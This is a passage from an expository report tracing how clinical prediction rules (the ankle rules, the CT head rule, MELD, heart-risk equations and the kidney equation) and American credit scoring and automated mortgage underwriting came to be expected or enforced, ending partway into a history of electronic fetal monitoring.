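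Some of the doctors Graham surveyed in 2001 found the rules too simple (15 per cent) or too rigid (13 per cent), and 17 per cent thought that using them made a lawsuit more likely. The worry about lawsuits is reasonable, because a doctor who follows the rules and misses a fracture has an injured patient who can sue. If a doctor ignores the rules and orders a needless X-ray, the patient loses only an hour and receives a tiny dose of radiation, so no court is ever likely to hear the case that would make following the ankle rules a duty. Bachmann and ter Riet (2004) argued that there would be little place for litigation if doctors used the rules as part of a broad social consensus. They may well be right, but somebody would have to establish that consensus first, and doctors who adopt the rules before then each take the legal risk alone.

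Aids that warn of danger work in the opposite way, because a doctor who ignores a warning may be left with both an injured patient and a record of the warning, as happened with electronic fetal monitoring.

### The Canadian CT head rule

Stiell's group published a similar rule for head injuries in 2001. It applies to patients who briefly lost consciousness, lost some memory or were confused after a blow, but who are alert or nearly so when a doctor sees them. The rule calls for a CT scan if the patient:

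- is not fully alert two hours after the injury;
- may have an open or depressed skull fracture;
- shows any sign of a fracture at the base of the skull;
- has vomited at least twice;
- is 65 or older;
- cannot remember more than half an hour before the blow; or
- was hurt in a dangerous way, for example when a car struck them on foot.

Before the rule existed, 97 per cent of Canadian emergency doctors surveyed said they would consider using one, according to *Adherence to the Canadian CT Head Rule*. In *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule*, Stiell, Clement and Grimshaw (2010) tested a way to get it into practice. They paired 12 hospitals and chose one of each pair at random to introduce the rule. At those six, the doctors agreed to order scans according to the rule, attended a one-hour teaching session and received pocket cards. To order any head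 scan, they also had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form or write down a reason for overriding it.

At the six hospitals that introduced the rule, the share of patients scanned rose from 62.8 to 76.2 per cent. At the other six it rose from 67.5 to 74.1 per cent, and the difference between the two increases could easily have been due to chance. Among patients whose forms could be checked, the rule identified all 88 with important brain injuries. Doctors ordered 141 scans that the rule did not call for.

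Earlier work had suggested that doctors who followed the rule exactly would scan about 62.4 per cent of patients, and the six hospitals were already close to that rate, so there was little room for improvement. To explain why scanning increased, doctors told the researchers that scanners had become easy to reach, that a scan got patients out of a crowded department sooner, and that scanning had become the local standard of care. Doctors were required to consult the rule and to give reasons for overriding it, but nobody enforced this, and many said they could bypass the form without any consequence.

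Doctors did respond to some rules. At about the same time, the same group used nearly the same programme in the same hospitals for a rule about neck X-rays, and X-rays fell. The review *Effectiveness of implementation strategies* describes a later head-scan trial that added audits and feedback to the reminders, but scanning fell only from 41.5 to 39.8 per cent. Morgenstern (2023) argues in an emergency medicine blog post, *We should stop using the Canadian CT head rule*, that doctors should drop the rule because it should be judged by its effect on practice, and the 2010 trial showed no benefit and possible harm. That goes further than the evidence, since a hospital that scans 90 per cent of such patients could still gain from the rule. Even so, whether doctors should follow a rule can remain unsettled after the rule has been accurate for two decades.

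### Maine's legal defence and Medicare's imaging rule

In 1990 Maine's legislature tried to remove the fear of lawsuits that can keep doctors from using a rule. It had panels of doctors write some 20 guidelines for a few specialties, including obstetrics, anaesthesia and emergency medicine. One of the emergency guidelines covered neck X-rays after an injury. From 1992, doctors who had joined the scheme could defend a malpractice claim by showing that they had followed the relevant guideline, but a patient could not use the same guideline to prove that a doctor who ignored it was negligent. The scheme took effect in a specialty only if at least half of the doctors joined, and enough of them did.

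Doctors hardly ever raised the defence, and the state's insurance bureau found no measurable effect on claims or premiums. Maine let the scheme lapse at the end of the decade. The scheme is weak evidence about whether legal protection changes behaviour, since so few claims fell within the guidelines. It created no obligation because doctors lost nothing by ignoring a guideline and gained from following one only if they were later sued over that decision.

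In 2014 Congress passed a law requiring doctors to consult approved decision software before ordering CT and certain other advanced scans for patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Doctors did not have to follow the software's advice, but Medicare would refuse to pay for a scan without a record that they had consulted it. The government postponed the start several times, then began a test period in 2020 in which it refused no payments. It never moved beyond the test period, and it withdrew the regulations from January 2024 because it could not find a reliable way to check the consultations as claims came in.

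### The MELD score and the queue for livers

Until 2002, the American system for allocating scarce donor livers sorted most patients into a few broad classes of urgency and ranked them within each class largely by time on the waiting list. The classes depended partly on how doctors judged a patient's confusion or the fluid in the abdomen. Doctors could also help patients by listing them long before they needed a liver. A federal regulation that took effect in 2000 required the national transplant network to rank patients by medical urgency using objective criteria and to rely less on waiting time.

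A suitable score had just appeared. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic had developed it to predict which patients would die soon after a procedure that relieves pressure in the veins of the liver, and they published it in 2000. They called a revised version the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, and in 2001 they reported that it also predicted death in several other groups with liver disease. It uses three blood tests: bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails; the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots; and creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. The version that the network adopted was:

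MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the score ranges from 6 to 40. A hypothetical patient with a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2 scores 17. If his kidneys worsen and his creatinine reaches 2.0, his score rises to 22, and he moves ahead of everyone with the same blood type in his area who scores between 17 and 21.

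The network began ranking patients by MELD on 27 February 2002, about two years after the score was first published. Nobody ran a trial to test whether the new ranking would reduce deaths. The evidence was that MELD predicted deaths better than the older clinical score. Among more than 3,000 patients on the list, it ranked a patient who would die within three months above one who would survive about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the older score. New registrations fell by about 12 per cent in the first year after the change, because listing patients early no longer helped them.

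MELD is an almost pure case of a duty to follow. A surgeon may turn down a liver offered to his patient, but he cannot choose who gets it instead. If he thinks the score understates his patient's danger, he can ask a review board for extra points. Patients with certain liver cancers receive extra points under standard rules, because their blood tests can look good while the tumour grows. The network changed the formula for every hospital in 2016, to include sodium, and again in 2023, partly because the old one had underrated how ill women were.

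Bypassing the transplant list also brought penalties. In 2005 St Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles halted its liver transplants after it found that in 2003 its staff had given a liver to the 52nd patient on the list and falsified records to hide it.

The ankle rules had better evidence than MELD, including controlled trials of their effect on practice, but adopting them meant that thousands of doctors each had to change what they did in private. MELD was adopted quickly mostly because one body already controlled the waiting list and only had to change how it sorted it, and because the federal government had demanded an objective ranking before the score existed.

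### Heart-risk equations

The Framingham study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, and from the 1970s its researchers published equations that estimate a person's chance of heart disease from factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Guidelines later tied treatment to these estimates. The American cholesterol guideline of 2001 recommended the most intensive treatment for people with a ten-year risk above 20 per cent. In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association introduced the "pooled cohort equations", which covered strokes as well as heart attacks, and recommended that doctors consider a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) for most people aged 40 to 75 whose risk was at least 7.5 per cent.

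Within days, two Harvard researchers, Paul Ridker and Nancy Cook, reported that in three other groups of patients the new equations predicted 75 to 150 per cent more heart attacks and strokes than occurred. The equations' developers replied that the patients in those groups were unusually healthy and that many had started treatment during the study. The equations stayed in the guidelines for more than a decade.

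In 2023 the American Heart Association published PREVENT to replace them. Its developers used the records of more than six million people, compared with about 25,000 for the older equations. PREVENT adds kidney function and heart failure, starts at age 30 instead of 40, and leaves out race, whereas the older equations had separate versions by race. It also estimates much lower risks. In one comparison, the average ten-year risk of American adults aged 40 to 75 was 8.0 per cent by the old equations and 4.3 per cent by PREVENT. If doctors used PREVENT with the old treatment thresholds, about 14 million fewer Americans would qualify for statins. In August 2025 the American guideline on high blood pressure switched to PREVENT.

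A person with the same blood pressure and cholesterol could thus be above the treatment threshold one year and well below it the next. Following the old equation would have given a doctor a good defence until the guideline changed, but a weak one afterwards. Doctors are expected to follow whichever version the guideline currently names, which helps explain why professional bodies rarely make such a threshold an absolute duty.

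Britain did adopt the mildest kind of enforcement. From 2009 the National Health Service paid general practices partly according to how many patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure had had a formal risk assessment with an approved tool. The payments depended only on consulting the tool, and there is little evidence that consulting such tools helps patients. A 2017 Cochrane Collaboration review of 41 trials found that giving doctors or patients risk scores made little or no difference to heart attacks and strokes, though it slightly improved blood pressure and cholesterol.

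### The race term in the kidney equation

The equations used to estimate kidney function show how an official score can lose its standing. Doctors judge kidney function by the filtration rate, the amount of blood the kidneys clean each minute. Measuring this rate directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine in the blood. An equation published in 1999 did this using age, sex and race, and from 2002 a national guideline recommended estimates of this kind. The equation multiplied the estimate by about 1.21 if the patient was Black, and its 2009 successor multiplied it by 1.159. The developers had found that Black participants in their studies had higher filtration rates than other participants with the same creatinine level. They suggested that greater muscle mass might be the reason, but the evidence for that was poor.

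The multiplier mattered most at the threshold for kidney transplant waiting time. An American patient who is not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time when their filtration rate is 20 or less. If the 2009 equation gives a Black patient an estimate of 22, removing the multiplier lowers it to 19, and the patient qualifies. At two Boston hospitals, researchers found that removing the multiplier would lower the estimates of 64 of about 2,000 Black patients with kidney disease enough to qualify. Doctors had not referred, assessed or listed any of the 64 for a transplant.

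Pressure to remove the term came mostly from medical students and younger doctors. Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, dropped it in 2017 after students objected, and several more hospitals followed in 2020 during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. That August the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force. Some kidney specialists warned that simply deleting the term would make the estimates for Black patients too low, which could keep them from getting drugs that doctors avoid when the kidneys are weak, or from donating a kidney.

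In September 2021 the task force recommended a new equation, refitted without race. The 2009 equation had overestimated the measured rate by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others, so the overall fit was no better. The task force judged these errors acceptable in an equation that did not use race.

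The transplant network then made the change compulsory, forbidding hospitals from 27 July 2022 to use any estimate that included race when they listed patients. The old equation had gone from recommended to forbidden, for this purpose, in 20 years. Most of that shift came in the last two years, after the task force was created.

Some patients had already joined the queue late because of the old equation. From January 2023 the network required hospitals to tell their waiting patients about the change, look for Black patients whose old test results would have qualified them sooner, and apply within a year to have those patients' waiting time backdated. By March 2024 more than 14,000 patients had gained waiting time, on average about two years, which moved other patients back in the queue. The remedy depended on hospitals finding old laboratory results, and it did nothing for people who had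 died or had never been referred. In April 2023 one Black patient, Anthony Randall, sued the network's operator and his hospital over the time he had lost.

The case counts as an unusual reversal because the accepted equation changed, but hospitals still have to estimate filtration rates to list most patients who are not on dialysis. A hospital that had followed the previously recommended equation exactly was left with thousands of records to correct.

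### The dates

The bedside rules and the official scores need separate dates.

| | First use | First controlled evidence | Majority use | Expected use | Penalised refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa ankle rules | 1992 | 1994 | By about 2001 in Canada and Britain, by doctors' own accounts | 2016 in England | None known |
| Canadian CT head rule | 2001 | 2010 | Uncertain | 2003 in England | None known |
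| MELD | 2000 | None on patients' outcomes | 2002 | 2002 | 2005 |
| Heart-risk equations | 1970s | By 2000 | Uncertain | 2001 in the United States | 2009 in Britain, through lost payments |

The English dates for the two bedside rules are the dates of national guidelines. *Assessing Compliance With Ottawa Foot and Ankle Rules in the Emergency Department* confirms that the guidelines include the ankle rules, and hospitals audit their doctors against the rules. But an audit that leads only to a poster and a reminder is hardly a penalty, so both rules count as censored, with waits of at least 34 years for the ankle rules and 25 for the head rule.

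MELD became compulsory about two years after it was first published, and a hospital was penalized for breaking the ranking three years after that. Heart-risk equations were in use for more than thirty years before anyone lost a payment over them. Probably no court has yet held a doctor negligent merely for declining to calculate a heart-risk score.

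## Credit scoring in American lending, 1956 to 2026

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay a loan. Most doctors could ignore clinical prediction rules, which work in much the same way, but American mortgage lenders have found credit scores hard to ignore since 1995. Many lenders sell their loans soon after making them, and that year the two largest buyers started asking for scores.

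Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded Fair, Isaac and Company in 1956. Two years later they built the first commercial scoring system for American Investment, a finance company in St Louis, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Until then, loan officers had judged each application from experience.

### How a scorecard works

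To build a scorecard, a statistician takes several thousand old loans and sorts them into good and bad, for example by whether the borrower ever fell three months behind. The statistician then looks for facts known at the time of application that differ between the two groups, such as late payments on other debts. Each fact is worth a number of points, and the applicant's score is the total.

The score stands for odds, meaning the number of good loans for each bad one. On a typical scorecard the score rises with the logarithm of the odds, so a fixed number of points always doubles them. Suppose that 20 points double the odds and that a score of 600 means 15 good loans for each bad one (all figures in this example are invented). Then:

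score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 15)

| Score | Good loans for each bad one | Share of loans that go bad |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 15 | 6.3% |
| 620 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 640 | 60 | 1.6% |
| 660 | 120 | 0.8% |

The logarithm lets a clerk add instead of multiply. If past homeowners had odds of repaying of 30 to 1 and renters 15 to 1, owning a home doubles the odds and earns 20 points. If people with no late payments had four times the odds of everyone else, a clean record earns 40. An applicant with both would get 60 extra points, which means eight times the odds. But if homeowners also tend to pay on time, awarding full points for both would count some of the same evidence twice. So the statistician estimates all the points together, usually with a regression, and each fact earns points only for what it adds to the others.

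A score becomes advice only when a lender chooses a cut-off. A lender that earns $200 on each good loan and loses $6,000 on each bad one breaks even at odds of 30 to 1, which correspond to a score of 620, so it should lend to people who score at least that. Statisticians have repayment records only for loans that lenders made, so a scorecard's estimates for people like those whom loan officers turned down are partly guesswork.

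### The equal-credit law

Department stores and finance companies began using credit scoring in the late 1950s. The Federal Reserve reported that most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers used it by the end of the 1970s. No outside body forced lenders to adopt it. They did so to save money, because they made huge numbers of small loans and scoring a few million applications cost little more than scoring a few hundred.

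Congress then gave statistical scorecards a legal advantage. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress extended it to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The ban on age discrimination was a problem for scorecards because age helps to predict repayment. Congress let lenders score age only in a system that was "demonstrably and statistically sound", and even then they could not deduct points because an applicant was elderly.

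The Federal Reserve's Regulation B set out the test for a credit scoring system. The lender must derive the system by comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from the reasonably recent past, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and check periodically that it still predicts. Any other method counts as judgmental, and a lender that uses one generally may not treat age itself as a predictor. The law thus rewarded lenders for scoring properly but did not require them to score applicants.

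The 1976 changes also gave people who were refused credit the right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot just reply that the applicant's score was too low. With a scorecard, the reasons are easy to find. If applicants who just pass average 35 points for the length of their credit history and 50 for their payment record, someone who earned 10 and 45 fell short mainly on length of history, so the lender gives that reason first. Comparing points this way works less well for a formula in which the effect of each fact depends on all the others, so the duty to explain probably encouraged lenders to keep their scorecards simple.

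### The 1989 score and the mortgage buyers

A scorecard built for one bank's customers did not work for a department store's. In 1989 Fair, Isaac released a general-purpose score, now known as the FICO score, that any lender could buy. It used only the records of credit bureaus, companies that collect people's payment histories from lenders. The score caught on slowly at first. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* quotes a former product manager who remembers hosting many lunches to explain scoring to mortgage brokers.

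Mortgage lenders reasonably doubted credit scoring. The leading economic theory of the time held that borrowers defaulted when their house was worth sufficiently less than their debt, whatever their record with credit cards. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018) describes the evidence that changed lenders' minds. Freddie Mac found that borrowers with scores under 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those with scores over 660. The ratio of a borrower's debt payments to income, which lenders had always watched closely, predicted default only weakly.

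Congress chartered Freddie Mac and its larger rival Fannie Mae to buy mortgages, so that lenders get their money back and can lend again. In July 1995 Michael Stamper, who managed risk at Freddie Mac, wrote to the lenders that sold it loans, asking for a basic review of applicants who scored above 660, a fuller one between 620 and 660, and particular caution below 620. He wrote that, in the absence of "extenuating circumstances", lenders should take a score below 620 as a strong sign that the applicant was not willing enough to repay. This came close to requiring lenders to follow the score below 620, while for higher scores they only had to consult it. Fannie Mae recommended the same cut-offs within a few months.

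American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* reported a threat in Fannie Mae's letter to lenders. A loan buyer can make a lender take back a loan that breaks the buyer's guidelines, along with any loss. Fannie Mae's chairman had promised not to return old loans just because their scores looked poor in hindsight, but the letter limited that promise to a transitional period. Lenders would also soon have to supply each borrower's name and Social Security number so that Fannie Mae could look up the scores itself, which meant that a lender that refused to use scores would know less about its own loans than Fannie Mae did.

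The two buyers also put pressure on each other. Freddie Mac was already using scores to check the loans it bought. If Fannie Mae had not done the same, lenders could have sold Fannie Mae the loans that Freddie Mac was likely to question. The letter warned lenders not to do this. American Banker concluded that lenders had no "genuine alternatives".

Freddie Mac at first asked for FICO scores as an aid to manual review, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. Marketplace instead says that in 1995 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae decided to require a score for every mortgage application. Freddie Mac's request had much the same effect as a rule because so many lenders depended on the two buyers.

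### Automated underwriting

Underwriters decide whether a loan is safe enough to make. In the early 1990s human underwriters still applied a series of limits, and an application that broke one could fail even if it was otherwise strong. They used their judgment in borderline cases, but mortgage defaults are rare, so few underwriters saw enough of them to learn which strengths made up for which weaknesses.

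Some companies tried to program computers to imitate their best underwriters. Countrywide, a large lender, introduced such a system in 1993. By 1995 people in the industry seriously doubted the accuracy of these programs, because their designers had copied the underwriters' reasoning without asking whether it was any good. Freddie Mac instead used past loans to work out which facts predicted default.

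An early result was a one-page worksheet that gave each loan risk units, with a limit of 15. In one example from Foote and his co-authors, a borrower with a 10 per cent deposit and debt payments above half of income gets 30 units for the debt, but a credit score over 790 takes off 16, so the loan passes with 14. In another, a borrower with the same deposit, much lower debts and a score of 640 gets 17 units and fails. Underwriters using the usual limit of 36 per cent of income for debt payments would have been inclined to decide both cases the other way.

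In 1995 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae released software that lenders could run themselves. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector used statistical rules from the start, while early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter mostly automated the company's existing guidelines. If Loan Prospector returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. If it returned "caution", an underwriter had to review the application by hand and could still approve it.

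Freddie Mac had bought about 1,000 loans made under a programme for lower-income buyers, and its inspectors suspected that many fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them on a scoring worksheet in a few hours, while human underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method rated about half the loans good enough to buy, but the two often chose different loans. Over the next three years, borrowers whose loans failed the worksheet fell 30 days behind nine times as often as those whose loans passed. Loans the underwriters approved did no better than those they rejected.

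Researchers later ran the same loans through Loan Prospector. The most useful results are for the loans on which the software and the underwriters disagreed, since only there does deferring to the software change the decision. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reports that the 1995 version accepted 21 per cent of all the loans against the underwriters' judgment, and these went seriously overdue at about a fifth of the average rate. It rejected another 27.5 per cent that the underwriters had accepted, and these went seriously overdue at 1.75 times the average rate. The 2000 version accepted 87 per cent of all the loans, and even this larger group had fewer bad loans than the 52 per cent that the underwriters chose.

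These results strongly favour the software, but Gates and colleagues worked for Freddie Mac, which sold it. The loans also came from one lender and one special programme. An underwriter had already approved each one, so the comparison doesn't cover applicants whom that underwriter had turned away.

### How quickly lenders adopted the software

*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) uses figures from the two companies' annual reports on the share of mortgages each bought that had gone through its own software.

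| Year | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

The companies had expected 80 to 85 per cent by 1999. Loan Prospector cost about $400 a loan in late 1995, and lenders also had to train staff and connect the software to their own computers. "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective", one lender said. Neither company accepted the other's verdicts, so a lender that wanted to sell to both had to pay twice. A wave of refinancing in 1998 changed many lenders' minds, because they could not hire underwriters fast enough for all the applications.

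The 60 per cent figure understates how common automated underwriting had become, because both companies let some large lenders use other systems. According to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), about two-thirds of all home mortgages went through some automated system by 2002. In 2023 Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems alone handled about two-thirds.

### Why buyers enforced it and courts did not

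A lender that ignores a credit score and makes a bad loan mostly hurts itself or whoever buys the loan. Neither has much need of negligence law, because the lender bears its own loss and the buyer has a contract. No court seems to have held a lender negligent for declining to use scores. Loan buyers enforced the use of scores, as charterers did with weather routing, but loan buyers could make demands of thousands of lenders at once.

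Lenders could in theory avoid credit scores by keeping their loans or selling them to other buyers, but these alternatives became less useful. Many lenders followed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines even for loans they meant to keep. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) describes how rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's then brought FICO scores into the private market for mortgage securities. A lender that didn't use scores was increasingly limited to lending its own money.

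Congress had chartered these buyers, and many investors assumed the government would rescue them, so they were not ordinary private companies. Bhide (2017) argues that American rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on scores, and that this helps explain why the United States turns many more loans into securities than Europe does. He may be right about the wider market, but the pressure on mortgage lenders in 1995 came in letters from the buyers of their loans.

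### Discrimination

Credit scores met political resistance because Black and Hispanic Americans have lower scores on average. Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked both companies for written assurance that automated underwriting would be good for borrowers. Inside Mortgage Finance mentioned class actions against the companies in *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased*, and also reported that the federal housing department was investigating whether the software hurt minority home buyers.

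Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac replied that the software was fairer than people. Gates and colleagues ran the 2002 applications through successive versions of Loan Prospector. The 1995 version accepted about 52 per cent of low- and moderate-income households and the 2002 version accepted 83 per cent, though a higher acceptance rate helps borrowers only if they can repay.

A 2007 study by the Federal Reserve, which did not sell scoring software, used the credit records of about 300,000 people. In every group, people with higher scores defaulted less. Scores barely changed when staff rebuilt their scoring model using only white borrowers, which suggests that the model's inputs were not proxies for race. On average, Black borrowers repaid somewhat less well than others with the same score, so the scores did not understate their creditworthiness. Recent immigrants repaid better than predicted because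 their short American credit records lowered their scores. The repayment data covered only people who had received credit, and the study did not settle whether it is fair to use records that reflect past inequality in income and wealth.

### Before and after 2008

Before scores, lenders mostly just approved or refused applicants. Poon argues that finely graded scores let lenders rank the people they had once refused according to risk and charge them accordingly, which helped create the market in subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit). Much of that market bypassed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but some of the loans reached their software. A Freddie Mac employee warned in an internal email of April 2004 that if lenders put only subprime loans through Loan Prospector, "it will miss some, maybe even a lot". A critic of the companies quoted the email in testimony that the House Oversight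 Democrats published in 2008.

A scorecard is based on what happened to past borrowers. If lenders start approving different people, or house prices fall, the odds at each score change, even if high scorers still repay more often than low scorers. In the invented example, 620 might mean 30 good loans for each bad one in normal years and only 8 in a slump. In August 2007, as the crisis was beginning, the Federal Reserve cautioned that its results came from 18 months of good economic conditions.

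The cut-offs also seem to have replaced some of the lenders' own checking. In 2010 the economist Benjamin Keys and colleagues compared subprime loans made to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. The most telling comparison was among loans for which the lender had little proof of income. The borrowers were nearly identical, but those just above 620 defaulted about 10 to 25 per cent more often, probably because lenders had checked those below it more carefully. Economists dispute whether lenders checked less above 620 because those loans were easier to sell or because mortgage buyers had made 620 a customary cut-off.

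Economists also disagree about whether automated underwriting raised house prices. Foote and colleagues found no large effect. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that prices rose more in areas where early users of Loan Prospector did more of the lending, because the program let people borrow more relative to their income. They also found that prices in different counties moved together more closely when lenders there used the same software. This matters even if the effect on prices was small, because a mistake in a widely used program reaches many lenders at once.

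Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept using credit scores after the crash. The government took control of both companies in September 2008, and they made lenders take back large numbers of loans from the boom. In later years, borrowers had never missed a payment on most of the returned loans, so a lender could have to take back a loan for breaking the rules even when it had judged the borrower correctly. In 2010 Congress required lenders to check that borrowers could afford their loans, but the rules that followed generally treated any loan the two companies would buy as meeting that requirement.

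Underwriters could still assess loans by hand, but they could approve fewer people that way. In 2018 Fannie Mae accepted debt payments of up to 50 per cent of income if its software approved the loan. For a loan underwritten by hand, the limit was usually 36 per cent, or 45 per cent if the borrower had a high enough credit score and enough savings.

### Rival scores

The main change since then has been who supplies the score. In 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the two buyers and has controlled them since 2008, approved two newer scores, FICO 10T from Fair, Isaac and VantageScore 4.0 from a company that the three national credit bureaus own. Both can count rent, utility and phone payments if a bureau has records of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Adopt Alternative Credit Scores* (2024). In July 2025 the agency's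 director, Bill Pulte, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 instead of the old FICO score.

The market took another year to open fully. In July 2026 the agency released scores for loans from 2013 to 2025 so that lenders could test the new models against the old one (Dodd Frank Update, *FHFA releases historical GSE credit score data*, 2026). Pulte ended the limited rollout of VantageScore in September (Once, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*, 2026). That month, 37 per cent of the applications in Fannie Mae's software included a VantageScore (Bolivar, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, 2026). The figure may overstate the change, because an application can include a VantageScore without the lender relying on it.

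FICO 10T is further behind. More than 70 lenders had signed up for it by July 2026 (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*), but FHFA's target for full use at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is September 2028 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). That would be six years after FICO 10T was approved, as long as the original FICO score took to get from its release to Freddie Mac's letter.

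Replacing a score is slow partly because lenders, insurers and investors have learned what the old numbers mean. A 700 from one company need not mean the same risk of default as a 700 from another. If lenders see both scores and submit whichever is higher, loans with a given score will become riskier on average. *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) quotes a mortgage lender with 44 years in the business who expects a long wait before VantageScore becomes standard.

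Fannie Mae came closer to reducing its reliance on scores in November 2025, when it dropped the minimum score of 620 for loans that go through its software. But the software still weighs the borrower's credit history among other factors, so a more complicated statistical model replaced the cut-off. The reliance on a formula continued, as it did when the kidney equation changed. Lenders can increasingly choose between scores, but few can lend without using a score or the software.

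### The five dates

Credit scoring took 37 years to become obligatory if the count starts with the first commercial scorecard in 1958, or six years if it starts with the general-purpose score in 1989.

| | Scoring in general | The general-purpose score in mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 1958 | 1989 |
| First controlled evidence | Uncertain | 2000 |
| Majority use | By about 1980, among the largest lenders | 2000 |
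| Expected use | 1995 | 1995 |
| Penalised refusal | 1995 at the earliest | 1995 at the earliest |

Lenders tested early scorecards privately and published little, so the first controlled evidence for scoring in general is hard to date. For mortgages, the date is 2000, when a Freddie Mac economist published the comparison between the worksheet and the underwriters, five years after the buyers began pressing lenders to use scores. The date for majority use is based on the share of loans that went through the buyers' software. Lenders who underwrote by hand used scores too, so most lenders may have been using them before 2000.

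The date of the first penalty is the least certain. By late 1995 Freddie Mac was checking scores on the loans it bought, and Fannie Mae had told lenders it would do the same after a transition, but it is unknown which lender first lost a sale or had to buy back a loan for ignoring a score. The 37-year wait also combines different markets. Stores and card issuers had used scoring for decades without outside enforcement, while mortgage lenders had barely tried it before the 1990s.

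## Electronic fetal monitoring, 1957 to 2026

The electronic fetal monitor records an unborn baby's heart rate throughout labour. American mortgage lenders adopted credit scores because the companies that bought their loans asked for them, but obstetricians adopted the monitor without any such outside demand. It was already common in teaching hospitals in 1976, when the first randomised trial found more caesareans with monitoring and no benefit to babies. Doctors still use it in most American labours.

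In the older method, called intermittent auscultation, a midwife or nurse listens to the baby's heart at set intervals with a stethoscope or handheld ultrasound device and counts the beats.

### What the monitor records

A baby gets its oxygen through the placenta, and contractions briefly reduce the supply. Most babies cope with this, but if the shortage lasts too long, acid builds up in the baby's blood and the brain may be damaged. The brain helps to control the heart rate, so in theory a change in heart rate should reveal the shortage in time for someone to act.

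Doctors mainly hoped to prevent cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement caused by damage to the developing brain. In 1862 a London surgeon, William Little, had blamed it on the process of birth.

Most monitors measure the baby's heart rate with an ultrasound sensor on the mother's abdomen, and another sensor records her contractions. Once the waters have broken, staff can instead attach a spiral wire to the baby's scalp. Both methods produce a continuous tracing, or "strip", with the heart rate above the contractions.

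*Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), a guideline from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG), explains how to read a tracing. The normal baseline is 110 to 160 beats a minute. The rate should fluctuate around that baseline by 6 to 25 beats a minute, which doctors call moderate variability. Temporary drops in the rate are called decelerations. An early deceleration mirrors a contraction and is usually harmless. A late one reaches its lowest point after the contraction peaks, which may mean the placenta is not supplying enough oxygen. A variable deceleration is abrupt and often means something is squeezing the umbilical cord.

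Since 2008 American doctors have sorted tracings into three categories.

| Category | What the tracing shows | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| I, normal | Normal baseline, moderate variability, no late or variable decelerations | Continues ordinary care |
| II, indeterminate | Anything that fits neither of the other categories | Keeps watching, and tries remedies such as turning the mother, giving fluids or reducing the drugs that strengthen contractions |
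| III, abnormal | No variability, with repeated late or variable decelerations or a slow heart rate; or a smooth, wave-like pattern | Tries remedies at once, and delivers the baby quickly if the pattern persists |

The guideline gives fairly definite advice for Category III tracings, but these make up fewer than 1 per cent of tracings. According to Schifrin (2020), in *Electronic Fetal Monitoring*, 70 to 80 per cent of babies have a Category II tracing at some point in labour. The guideline sets no time limit for waiting in these cases, and the doctor has to decide whether to operate. More than a quarter of first caesareans in the United States follow a worrying tracing.

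### How it spread

In 1957 Edward Hon, a doctor and engineer at Yale, reported recording a baby's heartbeat electrically through the mother's abdomen. He later made an electrode for the baby's scalp in his home workshop. Hospitals began using monitors widely in the late 1960s. One estimate in 1969 was that monitoring every labour could save up to 20,000 babies a year and halve the number injured.

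Thacker (1989), in *The Impact of Technology Assessment and Medical Malpractice*, traces the spread of the monitors. By 1972 American hospitals had about 1,000. In 1976, 278 of the 279 obstetric training programmes in a national survey used them, and 77 per cent of the doctors in another survey thought every labour should be monitored electronically. Other hospitals were slower. Electronic monitoring was used in 47.7 per cent of American births in 1980, and in New York State the share reached 75 per cent by 1986. Nationally it was about 85 per cent in 2002. ACOG now puts the share at nearly 90 per cent, citing a 2011 study.

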